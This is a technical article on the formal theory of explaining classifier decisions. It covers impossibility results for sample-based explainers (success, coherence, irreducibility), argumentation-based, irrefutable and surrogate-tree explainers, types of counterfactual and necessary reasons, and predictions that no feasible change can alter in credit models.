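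Dropping irreducibility alone does not restore coherence. An explainer that returns every sample-based sufficient reason, including reducible ones, returns both {(f₂, 1)} and {(f₁, 1)}, so its explanations still conflict. To be coherent, an explainer must also leave out some valid explanations.

### From Anchors and LIME to the theorem

The theorem came from attempts to understand why LIME and Anchors sometimes give incorrect explanations. LIME (2016) approximates the classifier near one instance with a simpler model. Anchors (2018) searches for a rule that holds with high precision on instances generated around the one being explained. In 2021, Amgoud traced the errors to the tools' reliance on a proper subset of the feature space.

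Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues give a more recent example of such a fault. They trained a random forest on their nine-instance sample and ran Anchors, with a sampling size of 100, on the instance whose features all equal 1. Anchors returned the rule "A = 1, B = 1 and E = 1" for class 1. The rule also fits the instance (1, 1, 0, 1, 1), which the model assigns to class 0.

The theorem does not describe Anchors or LIME exactly. Anchors generates new instances for each explanation and accepts rules with some exceptions, and LIME scores the importance of features instead of returning sets of literals. But the theorem shows that requiring perfect precision on a sample would not make Anchors coherent.

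Amgoud's cautious function from 2021 discards every minimal sample-based reason that conflicts with one for another class. It explains none of the seven decisions in the hiking sample. In a talk that November, Amgoud concluded, without presenting an impossibility theorem, that researchers had to find a trade-off between properties. The talk listed functions that guarantee an explanation as one of the remaining challenges.

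In 2023, Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier stated that no "refined plausible explainer" satisfies both success and coherence. Irreducibility is already part of the definition, since a refined plausible explainer returns only minimal sample-based reasons. Without that restriction the statement would be false, because an explainer that returns the whole instance satisfies both success and coherence. In 2024, Amgoud and colleagues made irreducibility a separate property, which allowed them to ask what happens when an explainer does not satisfy it. They credit the first proof of the conflict to a 2023 journal article by Amgoud alone.

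### Giving up coherence

The simplest choice is to return the minimal sample-based reasons and accept that some conflict. This keeps success and irreducibility, and the deletion procedure finds each explanation quickly. CovAXp and similar recent programs work this way.

Conflicting explanations harm the people who receive them. In an example from Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier, a bank tells one customer that it accepted their loan application because they are 45 or younger, and tells another that it refused theirs because they earn 50,000 or less. A customer aged 30 with a salary of 40,000 fits both explanations and cannot tell from them whether to expect a loan. The customers who received the explanations may never notice the problem, because each explanation is true of its recipient and agrees with all the sampled decisions.

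### Giving up success

An explainer can instead stay silent when explanations conflict. In a longer paper, Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier, in *Leveraging Argumentation for Generating Robust Sample-based Explanations*, use argumentation theory, which studies how to choose among conflicting arguments. Their method has four steps:

1. Form an argument from each minimal sample-based reason and its class.
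2. Let two arguments attack each other if their reasons can fit the same instance but their classes differ.
3. Find the stable extensions. Since attacks are mutual, these are the sets of arguments that contain no conflict and to which no argument can be added without creating one.
4. Select some of the extensions and keep only the arguments that belong to all of them.

The function then explains an instance with the reasons in the remaining arguments that fit it and support its class. If step 4 selects every extension, the result is the cautious function from 2021. The new functions select only the extensions that have the most arguments, explain the most instances, or explain the most classes. All of these functions are coherent because the remaining arguments belong to a conflict-free set.

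The paper's example has seven instances, eight arguments and nine stable extensions. The cautious function explains none of the instances. Selecting the extensions with the most arguments explains five, but selecting those that explain the most instances explains only two. This is because three extensions explain six instances each but share only one argument. Using just one of them would explain six instances, although the choice would be arbitrary. No extension explains all seven, so this sample also proves the 2023 theorem.

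Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier tested the functions on five datasets, some of them shortened. In the first experiment, they built each dataset's whole feature space and computed explanations from random parts of it. The table gives the percentage of arguments that nothing attacked, first with half of the space and then with 93.75% of it. The last two columns come from a second experiment and give the percentage of instances that each function explained.

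| Dataset | Unattacked, 50% of space | Unattacked, 93.75% of space | Explained: most arguments | Explained: most instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.52 | 50.48 | 40 | 14 |
| Diabetes | 1.01 | 60.36 | 60 | 36 |
| Lending | 0.85 | 66.66 | 48 | 42 |
| Titanic | 3.48 | 50.74 | 43 | 81 |
| Recidivism | 0.04 | 38.96 | 48 | 96 |

The cautious function explained no instance in any dataset, and neither did the function that maximises the number of explained classes. Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier attribute the second function's failure to the datasets having only two classes. The other two functions did much better, but neither was consistently better than the other. On the Adult data, the better of the two left 60% of instances without an explanation.

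They treat unattacked arguments as correct explanations and conclude that a small part of the feature space rarely yields correct ones. However, an attacked argument may be correct, because a conflict means only that at least one of the two arguments is false. An unattacked argument may also be false. For example, if the sample contains (0, 0) with class 0 and (1, 0) with class 1, nothing attacks {(f₁, 0)} as an explanation of class 0, but the classifier may assign class 1 to (0, 1). The experiment therefore measures how common conflicts are. Conflicts are very common even when half of the feature space is known.

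### Giving up irreducibility

To keep both success and coherence, Amgoud and colleagues use envelopes. An envelope for a sample D is a set X of partial assignments that meets three conditions:

- Every member of X is a sample-based sufficient reason for some instance in D.
- No two members of X that explain different classes can fit the same possible instance.
- Every instance in D contains at least one member of X.

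A coherent explainer assigns an envelope to each classifier and sample, then explains each instance x by the members of the envelope that are part of x. Amgoud and colleagues prove that these are exactly the explainers that satisfy feasibility, success and coherence.

Every sample has at least one envelope, the sample itself, in which each instance is its own explanation. These explanations cannot conflict, because no instance can fit two different complete instances. Most samples have other envelopes. In the sample containing only (0, 0) with class 0 and (0, 1) with class 1, each instance has two sufficient reasons, the whole instance and its value for f₂. None of these four reasons conflict, so an envelope can include either or both reasons for each instance. This gives 3 × 3 = 9 envelopes, though Amgoud and colleagues list only five.

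#### The irrefutable function

The irrefutable function returns every sample-based sufficient reason that conflicts with no such reason for another class. It resembles the cautious function from 2021 but also considers reasons that are not minimal, which is enough to guarantee success. The whole instance x is always irrefutable, because any set that fits the same instance as the whole of x must be part of x, and a part of x cannot be a valid reason for another class.

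In the three-instance example, {(f₂, 1)} and {(f₁, 1)} conflict, so the function drops both and can return only whole instances. For (0, 1), it returns {(f₁, 0), (f₂, 1)}, which is reducible because {(f₂, 1)} alone is valid in the sample.

Testing whether a reason E is irrefutable takes polynomial time, although there may be exponentially many reasons for other classes. For each sampled instance z of another class, the program removes the literals that contradict E and tests whether the remaining literals are a sufficient reason for z's class. If they are, E has a conflict. If they are not, no subset of them is sufficient either, so z provides no conflict. There are at most m such instances and each test takes time of order mn, so the total is of order m²n. Amgoud and colleagues give the looser bound m²n².

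New data can remove an irrefutable explanation even if they are consistent with it. Suppose the sample contains (0, 0) with class 0 and (1, 0) with class 1. The function explains the class of (0, 0) by {(f₁, 0)}. If (1, 1) is added to the sample with class 1, {(f₁, 0)} still fits no sampled instance of class 1. But {(f₂, 1)} is now a reason for class 1, so (0, 1) fits two reasons for different classes. The function therefore drops {(f₁, 0)} and returns only the whole instance.

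#### The decision-tree surrogate

The surrogate function replaces the classifier κ with a simpler classifier σ that agrees with κ on every instance in the sample. It then explains σ's decisions over the whole feature space. The explanations are coherent because they are all sufficient reasons for a single classifier.

A suitable σ always exists. A decision tree with at most m − 1 internal nodes can separate m different instances and give each the right class. For binary features, standard algorithms build such a tree in O(n²m) time. A program can then remove any unnecessary literals from the path to a leaf, also in polynomial time.

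The explanations depend on the tree. In the three-instance example, two small trees agree with the whole sample:

| First feature tested | Tree's class for (1, 1) | Minimal explanation for (0, 1) | Minimal explanation for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1 | {(f₁, 0), (f₂, 1)} | {(f₁, 1)} |
| f₂ | 0 | {(f₂, 1)} | {(f₁, 1), (f₂, 0)} |

Each tree gives one instance a short explanation and the other a longer one, and the longer one is reducible in the sample. Each tree also assigns (1, 1) a class that nothing in the sample supports. If the real classifier assigns class 2 to (1, 1), both trees are wrong there and their short explanations are false.

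The next table compares the explainers. The two forms of irreducibility differ only in the last row, whose explainer needs access to the whole feature space.

| What the explainer returns | Success | Coherence | Irreducible in sample | Irreducible in feature space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every sample-based reason | yes | no | no | no |
| the minimal sample-based reasons | yes | no | yes | yes |
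| only the minimal ones without conflicts (2021) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| the whole instance | yes | yes | no | no |
| every irrefutable reason | yes | yes | no | no |
| every sufficient reason of a surrogate | yes | yes | no | no |
| the minimal reasons from the whole feature space | yes | yes | no | yes |

### The zoo

The 14-literal explanation of why the antelope is a mammal, mentioned earlier, comes from the irrefutable function. Amgoud and colleagues compare it with the results of other methods on the same zoo dataset, in which each animal belongs to one of seven classes, such as mammal, bird or fish. They assume the classifier labels all 101 animals correctly.

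| Method | Why is the antelope a mammal? | Why is the crow a bird? |
|---|---|---|
| minimal sample-based reason | {(milk, 1)} | {(feathers, 1)} |
| surrogate tree | {(milk, 1)} | {(milk, 0), (feathers, 1)} |
| irrefutable function | 14 literals | not reported |

The minimal reasons are incoherent because both would fit an animal that gives milk and has feathers. No animal in the dataset has both features, but the feature space includes such combinations.

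Removing any one literal from the irrefutable explanation leaves a set that conflicts with some reason for another class. The function has to avoid every possible conflict, including those with reasons that no explainer would return.

Amgoud and colleagues built the surrogate with ID3, a standard decision-tree algorithm. The tree classifies all 101 animals correctly and tests milk first, because that feature separates the mammals from the other animals. The antelope's explanation therefore has one literal instead of 14. The crow's explanation needs (milk, 0) as well as (feathers, 1), although every feathered animal in the dataset is a bird.

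The surrogate avoids the conflict by classifying every animal that gives milk as a mammal, whether or not it has feathers. A tree that tested feathers first would be just as accurate on the dataset. It would explain the crow by {(feathers, 1)} and the antelope by {(feathers, 0), (milk, 1)}, and it would classify an animal with both features as a bird. The dataset provides no evidence about which tree agrees with the classifier on such animals.

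### Whether irreducibility is the right property to give up

Amgoud and colleagues would give up irreducibility. They make a legal argument for keeping success, and argue that coherence must stay because explanations should not be wrong.

Coherent explanations can still be false, which weakens the argument about errors. Amgoud and colleagues prove that for every envelope, some classifier agrees with κ on the sample and makes all the envelope's explanations sufficient. Coherence therefore ensures that the explanations could all be true of one classifier, but that classifier may not be κ. The surrogate tree in the three-instance example is coherent whatever class κ assigns to (1, 1), but its short explanation is false in two of the three cases.

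A better argument for their choice is that irreducibility in the sample can force an explainer to remove literals that the guarantee depends on. In the sample that contained only (0, 0) and (0, 1), it ruled out the only real explanation for (0, 0) because one of that explanation's literals was unnecessary in the sample, though not over all instances. Giving up this form of irreducibility may therefore preserve useful information.

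How much a user loses depends on the function. The surrogate adds only one literal to the crow's explanation, while the irrefutable function adds 13 to the antelope's. But the surrogate's explanation is shorter because it relies on a guess about how the classifier treats instances outside the sample. An organisation that uses the surrogate should tell people that the explanations describe a tree rather than the classifier itself, and test how often the two agree on new instances.

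If the program can still query the classifier, it can also resolve conflicts that way. In the three-instance example, it could submit (1, 1), add the result to the sample and compute the explanations again. This one query completes the feature space and removes the conflict. Larger problems may need many queries, and the method can't be used when only old records remain.

In *Model-Agnostic Explanations by Consensus*, Mencía, Béjar and colleagues (2026) take a more cautious approach. They criticise the 2024 functions for their computing time, the size of their explanations and their assumptions about unknown instances. Their method starts from the complete instances of a class and drops a feature only when explanations of that class cover all its possible values. For example, {(f₁, 0), (f₂, 0), (f₃, 0)} and {(f₁, 0), (f₂, 0), (f₃, 1)} combine into {(f₁, 0), (f₂, 0)}. The method therefore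 permits an explanation only if every possible instance it fits is in the sample and has the right class.

These explanations are true for every classifier that agrees with the sample. They are coherent and remain valid when the sample grows, and a program can list them all in polynomial time. Success holds because the whole instance always qualifies as an explanation. Mencía and colleagues also prove that no other sample-based explanations are guaranteed to remain valid when data are added.

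They too give up irreducibility. In one of their examples, the sample contains six of the eight possible instances with three binary features. The set {(f₁, 0)} is a minimal sample-based reason for the class of (0, 0, 0), but their method rejects it because (0, 1, 0) is missing from the sample. The method allows {(f₁, 0), (f₂, 0)}, even though no sampled instance would contradict the set if (f₂, 0) were removed.

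Certainty requires a lot of data because an explanation that omits k two-valued features fits at least 2ᵏ possible instances, and all of them must be in the sample. With 101 zoo animals, k can be at most 6, so every explanation by this method would contain at least 10 of the 16 features. With 50 features and a sample of 1,000 instances, it would contain at least 41.

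## Counterfactual explanations and necessary reasons: success and non-triviality conflict

The explanations compared so far show why a classifier made a decision, while a counterfactual explanation shows why it didn't make another one, by showing how the decision could have been different. It can do this by naming the parts of a case without which its class is impossible. Some classes have no such parts, so an explainer that returns only such parts cannot satisfy both success and non-triviality.

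### Necessary reasons for a class

A set of literals is a necessary reason for a class when every instance of the class contains it. An instance that lacks any literal in a necessary reason therefore belongs to another class. Amgoud and Ben-Naim show that the necessary reasons for a class are exactly the subsets of its core literals, including the empty set.

In the college example, the necessary reasons for "admit" are {(E, 1)} and ∅. "Deny" has no core literal, so its only necessary reason is ∅. An explainer that satisfies coreness uses only core literals, so for "deny" it must violate either non-triviality or success.

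Almost every classifier with two classes has this problem. Suppose the literal (f, v) is core to one class. Every instance with a different value for f then belongs to the other class. If the other class also has a core literal, all these instances must contain it. But they have no literal in common unless f has only one other value, v′, in which case they share (f, v′). Both classes therefore have a core literal only when the classifier assigns classes by the value of a single two-valued feature.

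### The three functions of 2022

Amgoud and Ben-Naim define three core-literal explainers. One returns all the necessary reasons, another returns only the largest, which contains every core literal, and the third returns the smallest non-empty ones, which contain one core literal each. The table shows which of the ten properties each explainer satisfies.

| Property | All | Largest | Smallest non-empty |
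|---|---|---|---|
| Success | yes | yes | no |
| Non-triviality | no | no | yes |
| Irreducibility | yes | yes | yes |
| Feasibility | yes | yes | yes |
| Coreness, relevance and completeness | yes | yes | yes |
| Representativity | yes | yes | no |
| Exhaustivity | no | no | no |
| Coherence | no | no | no |

Exhaustivity fails because it is incompatible with coreness.

The explainer that returns the smallest non-empty reasons can violate coherence only if there are at least three classes. With two classes, usually at most one has any reasons. An example with three classes is a classifier that counts how many of two binary features equal 1. The explainer returns {(f₁, 0)} as a reason for the count 0 and {(f₂, 1)} as a reason for the count 2. Both fit the instance (0, 1), whose count is 1.

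### Why the largest necessary reason is irreducible

It may seem surprising that the explainer that returns the largest necessary reason satisfies irreducibility, since it includes every literal it can. The proof works for any necessary reason E for a class c:

1. Let l = (f, v) be a literal in E, and choose any instance x of c. Since E is necessary, x contains all of E.
2. Change the value of f in x. The new instance y still contains E \ {l}.
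3. Since y lacks l, which is core to c, y belongs to another class. It is the counterexample that irreducibility requires.

The explanation satisfies irreducibility because this property depends on whether the literals left after a removal are still sufficient for the class, not whether they are still necessary. On the OR classifier, only (0, 0) has class 0, so the largest necessary reason for class 0 is {(f₁, 0), (f₂, 0)}. Removing (f₂, 0) leaves {(f₁, 0)}, which is still necessary but no longer sufficient, because it also fits (0, 1), which has class 1. By symmetry, the same holds for removing (f₁, 0), so the pair is irreducible.

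Shortening a necessary reason also loses information. The user learns from the pair that class 0 requires both values, but learns only one of these requirements from {(f₁, 0)}. By contrast, a shorter sufficient reason is a stronger claim.

### Five types of counterfactual

Amgoud and Cooper extend the theory to single decisions and to the values that would change them. They distinguish five types of counterfactual for the decision on an instance x:

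- A **global necessary reason** is a non-empty set of literals that are core to the class of x.
- A **sceptical necessary reason** is a part of x such that changing all of its values, in any way, changes the class. The rest of x stays the same.
- A **global sufficient reason** is a partial assignment that fits no instance of x's class.
- A **sceptical sufficient reason** is a global sufficient reason that has no literal in common with x.
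- A **credulous sufficient reason** is a set of new values that changes the class when x takes them and otherwise stays the same.

These sufficient reasons rule out the class of x, whereas those in earlier sections guarantee it. With only two classes, a global sufficient reason against "deny" is an ordinary sufficient reason for "admit".

Amgoud and Cooper's example is a classifier that decides where to take a friend, given the temperature and the friend's favourite activity.

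| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hot** | beach | beach | beach |
| **Mild** | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| **Freezing** | cinema | cinema | mountain |

The next table gives the counterfactuals for three of the nine decisions and omits the feature names. A "pair" is a complete instance, such as {freezing, skiing}.

| Type | Hot, climbing (beach) | Mild, climbing (mountain) | Freezing, reading (cinema) |
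|---|---|---|---|
| global necessary | {hot} | none | none |
| sceptical necessary | {hot}, {hot, climbing} | {mild}, {climbing} | none |
| global sufficient | {mild}, {freezing}, 6 pairs | {hot}, {reading}, 7 pairs | {hot}, 5 pairs |
| sceptical sufficient | {mild}, {freezing}, 4 pairs | {hot}, {reading}, 3 pairs | {hot}, 3 pairs |
| credulous sufficient | {mild}, {freezing}, 4 pairs | {hot}, {freezing}, {reading}, {skiing}, 3 pairs | {hot}, {skiing}, 3 pairs |

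The set {skiing} is a credulous sufficient reason because, on a freezing day, replacing reading with skiing changes the decision from cinema to mountain. It is not a sceptical one because the classifier still outputs cinema for a skier on a mild day.

Of the explainers that return every explanation of one type, only those for global and credulous sufficient reasons satisfy success. The classifier assigns at least two classes, so some instance y has a different class from x. The whole of y is a global sufficient reason, and the values in y that x lacks form a credulous one. Explanations of the other three types may not exist. "Mountain" has no global necessary reason, and the decision on (freezing, reading) has no sceptical necessary reason. Sceptical sufficient reasons exist for all nine decisions here, but not for every classifier. The decision on x has one exactly when some instance that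 shares no value with x has a different class.

For example, the college denies the applicant (1, 1, 0, 0) and also the applicant with every feature reversed, (0, 0, 1, 1). The first applicant therefore has no sceptical sufficient reason, although gaining work experience would be enough to get them admitted. {(W, 1)} is only a credulous reason because people with work experience can still fail the exam.

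All five types satisfy non-triviality. The definition of a global necessary reason excludes the empty set, and for the other types an empty counterfactual would leave x and its class unchanged.

### Seven impossible combinations

Amgoud and Cooper use nine axioms. Success, non-triviality, feasibility and coreness are familiar, and so is equivalence, which requires all instances of a class to receive the same explanations. The other four correspond closely to the definitions above:

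- **Sceptical validity:** changing all the values in an explanation, in any way, changes the class.
- **Novelty:** an explanation has no literal in common with x.
- **Strong validity:** an explanation fits no instance of x's class.
- **Weak validity:** giving x the values in an explanation changes its class.

They prove that no explainer satisfies any of the following seven combinations of properties. Two of the proofs below use the beach example, and three use the XOR classifier, which assigns class 1 when exactly one of two binary features is 1.

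| Success together with | Why it is impossible |
|---|---|
| non-triviality and coreness | "Mountain" has no core literal, so only ∅ is available. |
| feasibility and sceptical validity | For (freezing, reading), changing either value or both can still lead to the cinema. |
| novelty and strong validity | Under XOR, every set of new values for (0, 0) also fits (1, 1), which has the same class. |
| non-triviality, feasibility and novelty | An explanation that is part of x but shares nothing with x is empty. |
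| feasibility and weak validity | If x already has the values in the explanation, adopting them changes nothing. |
| non-triviality, equivalence and feasibility | Under XOR, (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same class but no common literal, so only ∅ is part of both. |
| non-triviality, equivalence and novelty | Under XOR, (0, 0) and (1, 1) together contain all four literals, so only ∅ avoids both. |

Every row involves non-triviality, even when the table doesn't list it, because sceptical, strong and weak validity each imply it. All seven results are therefore conflicts between success, non-triviality and some further requirement. An explainer that always returns {∅} violates non-triviality, and therefore the three validity axioms, but satisfies the remaining five.

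Amgoud and Cooper also prove that these are the only conflicts. Any combination is possible unless the seven results and the implications between axioms exclude it.

Sceptical validity is a condition on what must happen when x loses the values in an explanation. If the explanation is not part of x, x has no such values to lose, so the condition holds automatically. All five types satisfy sceptical validity, but this is uninformative about the three types of sufficient reason.

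### Which axioms give which type

For each type, a representation theorem identifies the axioms that an explainer satisfies exactly when it returns only explanations of that type.

| Axioms | Type |
|---|---|
| coreness and non-triviality | global necessary |
| feasibility and sceptical validity | sceptical necessary |
| strong validity | global sufficient |
| novelty and strong validity | sceptical sufficient |
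| novelty and weak validity | credulous sufficient |

These theorems are easy to prove because the axioms nearly restate the definitions. They describe families of explainers rather than single functions.

Amgoud and Cooper make a small mistake when they classify the 2022 explainer, which returns the largest necessary reason, as a global necessary reason explainer. It returns {∅} when a class has no core literal, so it violates non-triviality and, by the theorem for that family, does not belong there.

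### Minimal change

Most programs that generate counterfactuals search for the smallest change that alters a decision. Amgoud and Cooper show that these programs return credulous sufficient reasons and differ in how they rank them. A ranking is faithful if it places every credulous sufficient reason for a decision above every other partial assignment. An explainer satisfies success, novelty and weak validity exactly when it always returns the partial assignments that some faithful ranking places highest.

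One direction follows from a ranking that puts the explainer's explanations first, the remaining credulous reasons second and everything else last. For the other direction, every decision has at least one credulous reason, so the top of a faithful ranking contains only credulous reasons and is never empty.

The theorem does not require the changes to be small. The decision on (freezing, reading) has five credulous reasons, so an explainer can return any of the 2⁵ − 1 = 31 non-empty selections of them, including one with only the largest changes. Requiring minimal change is an additional choice, and researchers make it in three main ways.

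- **By the features changed:** a counterfactual is minimal if no change to a smaller set of its features would alter the decision.
- **By the number of changes:** only counterfactuals with the fewest literals count.
- **By distance:** only those that lead to the nearest instance count, given some measure of distance.

Counting changes and comparing sets of changed features give different results for the applicant (1, 0, 1, 0), whom the college admits. The college would deny this applicant if they failed the exam, or if they were a first-time entrant without work experience. Both {(E, 0)} and {(F, 1), (W, 0)} are minimal when compared as sets, because changing F or W alone would not reverse the decision. Only {(E, 0)} is minimal by number of changes, since it changes one feature and the other changes two.

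The two methods agree in the beach example. For (mild, climbing), both return {hot}, {freezing}, {reading} and {skiing}, and for (freezing, reading), both return {hot} and {skiing}. Amgoud and Cooper's printed lists omit {freezing} and {skiing} for (mild, climbing) and {skiing} for (freezing, reading), although all of these meet their definition.

A distance can distinguish between explanations that make the same number of changes. If mild is closer to hot than freezing is, the only explanation for (hot, climbing) is {mild}. Amgoud and Cooper's definition would also allow {mild, climbing}, since it leads to the same instance at the same distance. The definition needs the condition that all values in the explanation differ from those in the original instance.

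Irreducibility is not one of the nine axioms. Its usual formula would not help keep changes small, because any explanation that fits an instance of another class is irreducible. A better version would require that removing any single literal stops the decision from changing.

Even this version would be weaker than minimality. Suppose a classifier assigns class 1 when an odd number of its three binary features equal 1. Changing all three values of (0, 0, 0) changes the class, but changing only two does not. So we cannot remove any single literal from the three-change explanation, although changing one value would have been enough.

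This makes minimality computationally hard to check. Amgoud and Cooper state that checking whether a counterfactual is minimal in the set of features it changes takes linear time. But their proof covers only the check that the decision changes, and leaves out whether changing a smaller set of features would also change it. The argument they use for minimality in the number of changes shows that the full check is co-NP-hard.

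### Do necessary reasons suit people better?

Amgoud and Cooper conclude that necessary reasons, when they exist, seem to fit human preferences better than sufficient ones. They cite cognitive science research finding that people prefer short explanations, and point out that a necessary reason covers many changes at once. The user can learn from the single explanation {hot} that any other temperature would rule out the beach, whereas there are eight global sufficient reasons against the beach. They did not test the five types of explanation on users.

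For single decisions, necessary reasons save space only where they are not guaranteed to exist. If all features have two values, each value can be changed in only one way. Every decision then has a sceptical necessary reason, but {(W, 0)} gives a denied applicant the same information as the credulous reason {(W, 1)}. If a feature has more than two values, a necessary reason summarises several changes, but it exists only if all of them alter the decision.

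This condition is hard to meet when a feature's values are ordered. In one of Amgoud and Cooper's examples, a bank refuses Alice a loan because she earns $20,000, and would have accepted her if she had earned $35,000. Her income is probably not a sceptical necessary reason, because the bank would presumably also refuse her if she earned $15,000. Refused applicants need an explanation more than successful ones do, but they are less likely to have a necessary reason.

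Evidence from users supports compact explanations more than it supports necessary reasons. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared four groups of participants, who received no explanation, feature importance scores, counterfactuals with a single value or counterfactuals with an interval of values. Only the intervals significantly improved both understanding and trust over no explanation. Like a necessary reason, an interval such as "an income above $35,000" covers many changes at once, but it does not require every other income to alter the decision. It could therefore help Alice even if she has no necessary reason.

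People do not always prefer the shortest explanation, either. In a user study in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), participants compared statements such as "Even if you asked for $65k you would be successful" with versions that also mentioned a fair credit score. They judged the longer version more useful 69% of the time. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) cites research in which doctors preferred the explanations with the most causes.

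A weaker definition would ensure that necessary reasons exist. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) uses the term for a minimal part of the instance that changes the decision if someone alters it "properly". Here, {freezing} is a necessary reason for choosing the cinema for a reader, because a hot day would change the decision, though a mild one would not. Success and non-triviality then both hold. Amgoud and Cooper object that such reasons do not specify which change works, and call them "of no use to a human user". That seems too harsh, since the user at least learns which feature to ask about.

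An explainer could also return sceptical necessary reasons when they exist and credulous sufficient reasons otherwise. It would satisfy success and non-triviality, but each output would need a label showing which kind of reason it is. Without the label, "hot" could mean either a value to move away from or one to move towards.

### Counterfactuals that nobody can act on

Credulous sufficient reasons always exist, but the changes they describe may be impossible. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two features: whether someone has applied for a loan before and whether they are at least 60. Both features can change from 0 to 1 but never back. The most accurate classifier for the example's data refuses only people who have applied before and are at least 60. Each of their three credulous sufficient reasons would require them to become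 younger, undo an earlier application, or both.

Kothari and colleagues call a prediction fixed when no feasible change would alter it. They trained three kinds of model on each of three credit datasets and calculated the percentage of refused applicants whose predictions were fixed.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 22.2 | 22.3 | 31.3 |
| German credit | 7.4 | 7.1 | 28.6 |
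| Give Me Credit | 15.6 | 16.5 | 0.2 |

The figures account only for constraints that apply to everyone, such as being unable to become younger. Individuals face further limits, so the real percentages are probably higher.

An explainer that returns only feasible changes must violate success for these applicants. Amgoud and Cooper acknowledge that requiring explanations to be actionable can have this effect. The correct answer here is that no feasible change exists, and a program that always suggests something would mislead people. On the FICO data with XGBoost, the popular program DiCE suggested changes for 57.3% of refused applicants. The suggested change was impossible for 42.1% of refused applicants, or almost three quarters of those who received a suggestion.

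DiCE found nothing for the other 42.7%, but about half of them did have a feasible option. An empty answer therefore shows that a person has no feasible option only if the program has searched every feasible change. Kothari and colleagues do this by listing all the instances a person can reach and checking the class of each. Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, search for regions of the feature space in which every prediction is fixed. A developer can then find these regions before anyone applies, and without a dataset.

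Even a feasible counterfactual may not tell people what to do. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that counterfactuals describe what would have to change but not how to change it, and that they often ignore causal links such as the effect of income on savings. According to *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026), people generally find counterfactuals more actionable than lists of important features, but a counterfactual that does not match their needs may be worse than such a list.

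A counterfactual that nobody can act on may still help someone challenge a decision. Lawless and colleagues mention a British liver allocation model that prevented young patients from receiving a transplant, however ill they were. Patients cannot change their age, but an explanation that mentions age would give them grounds to object.
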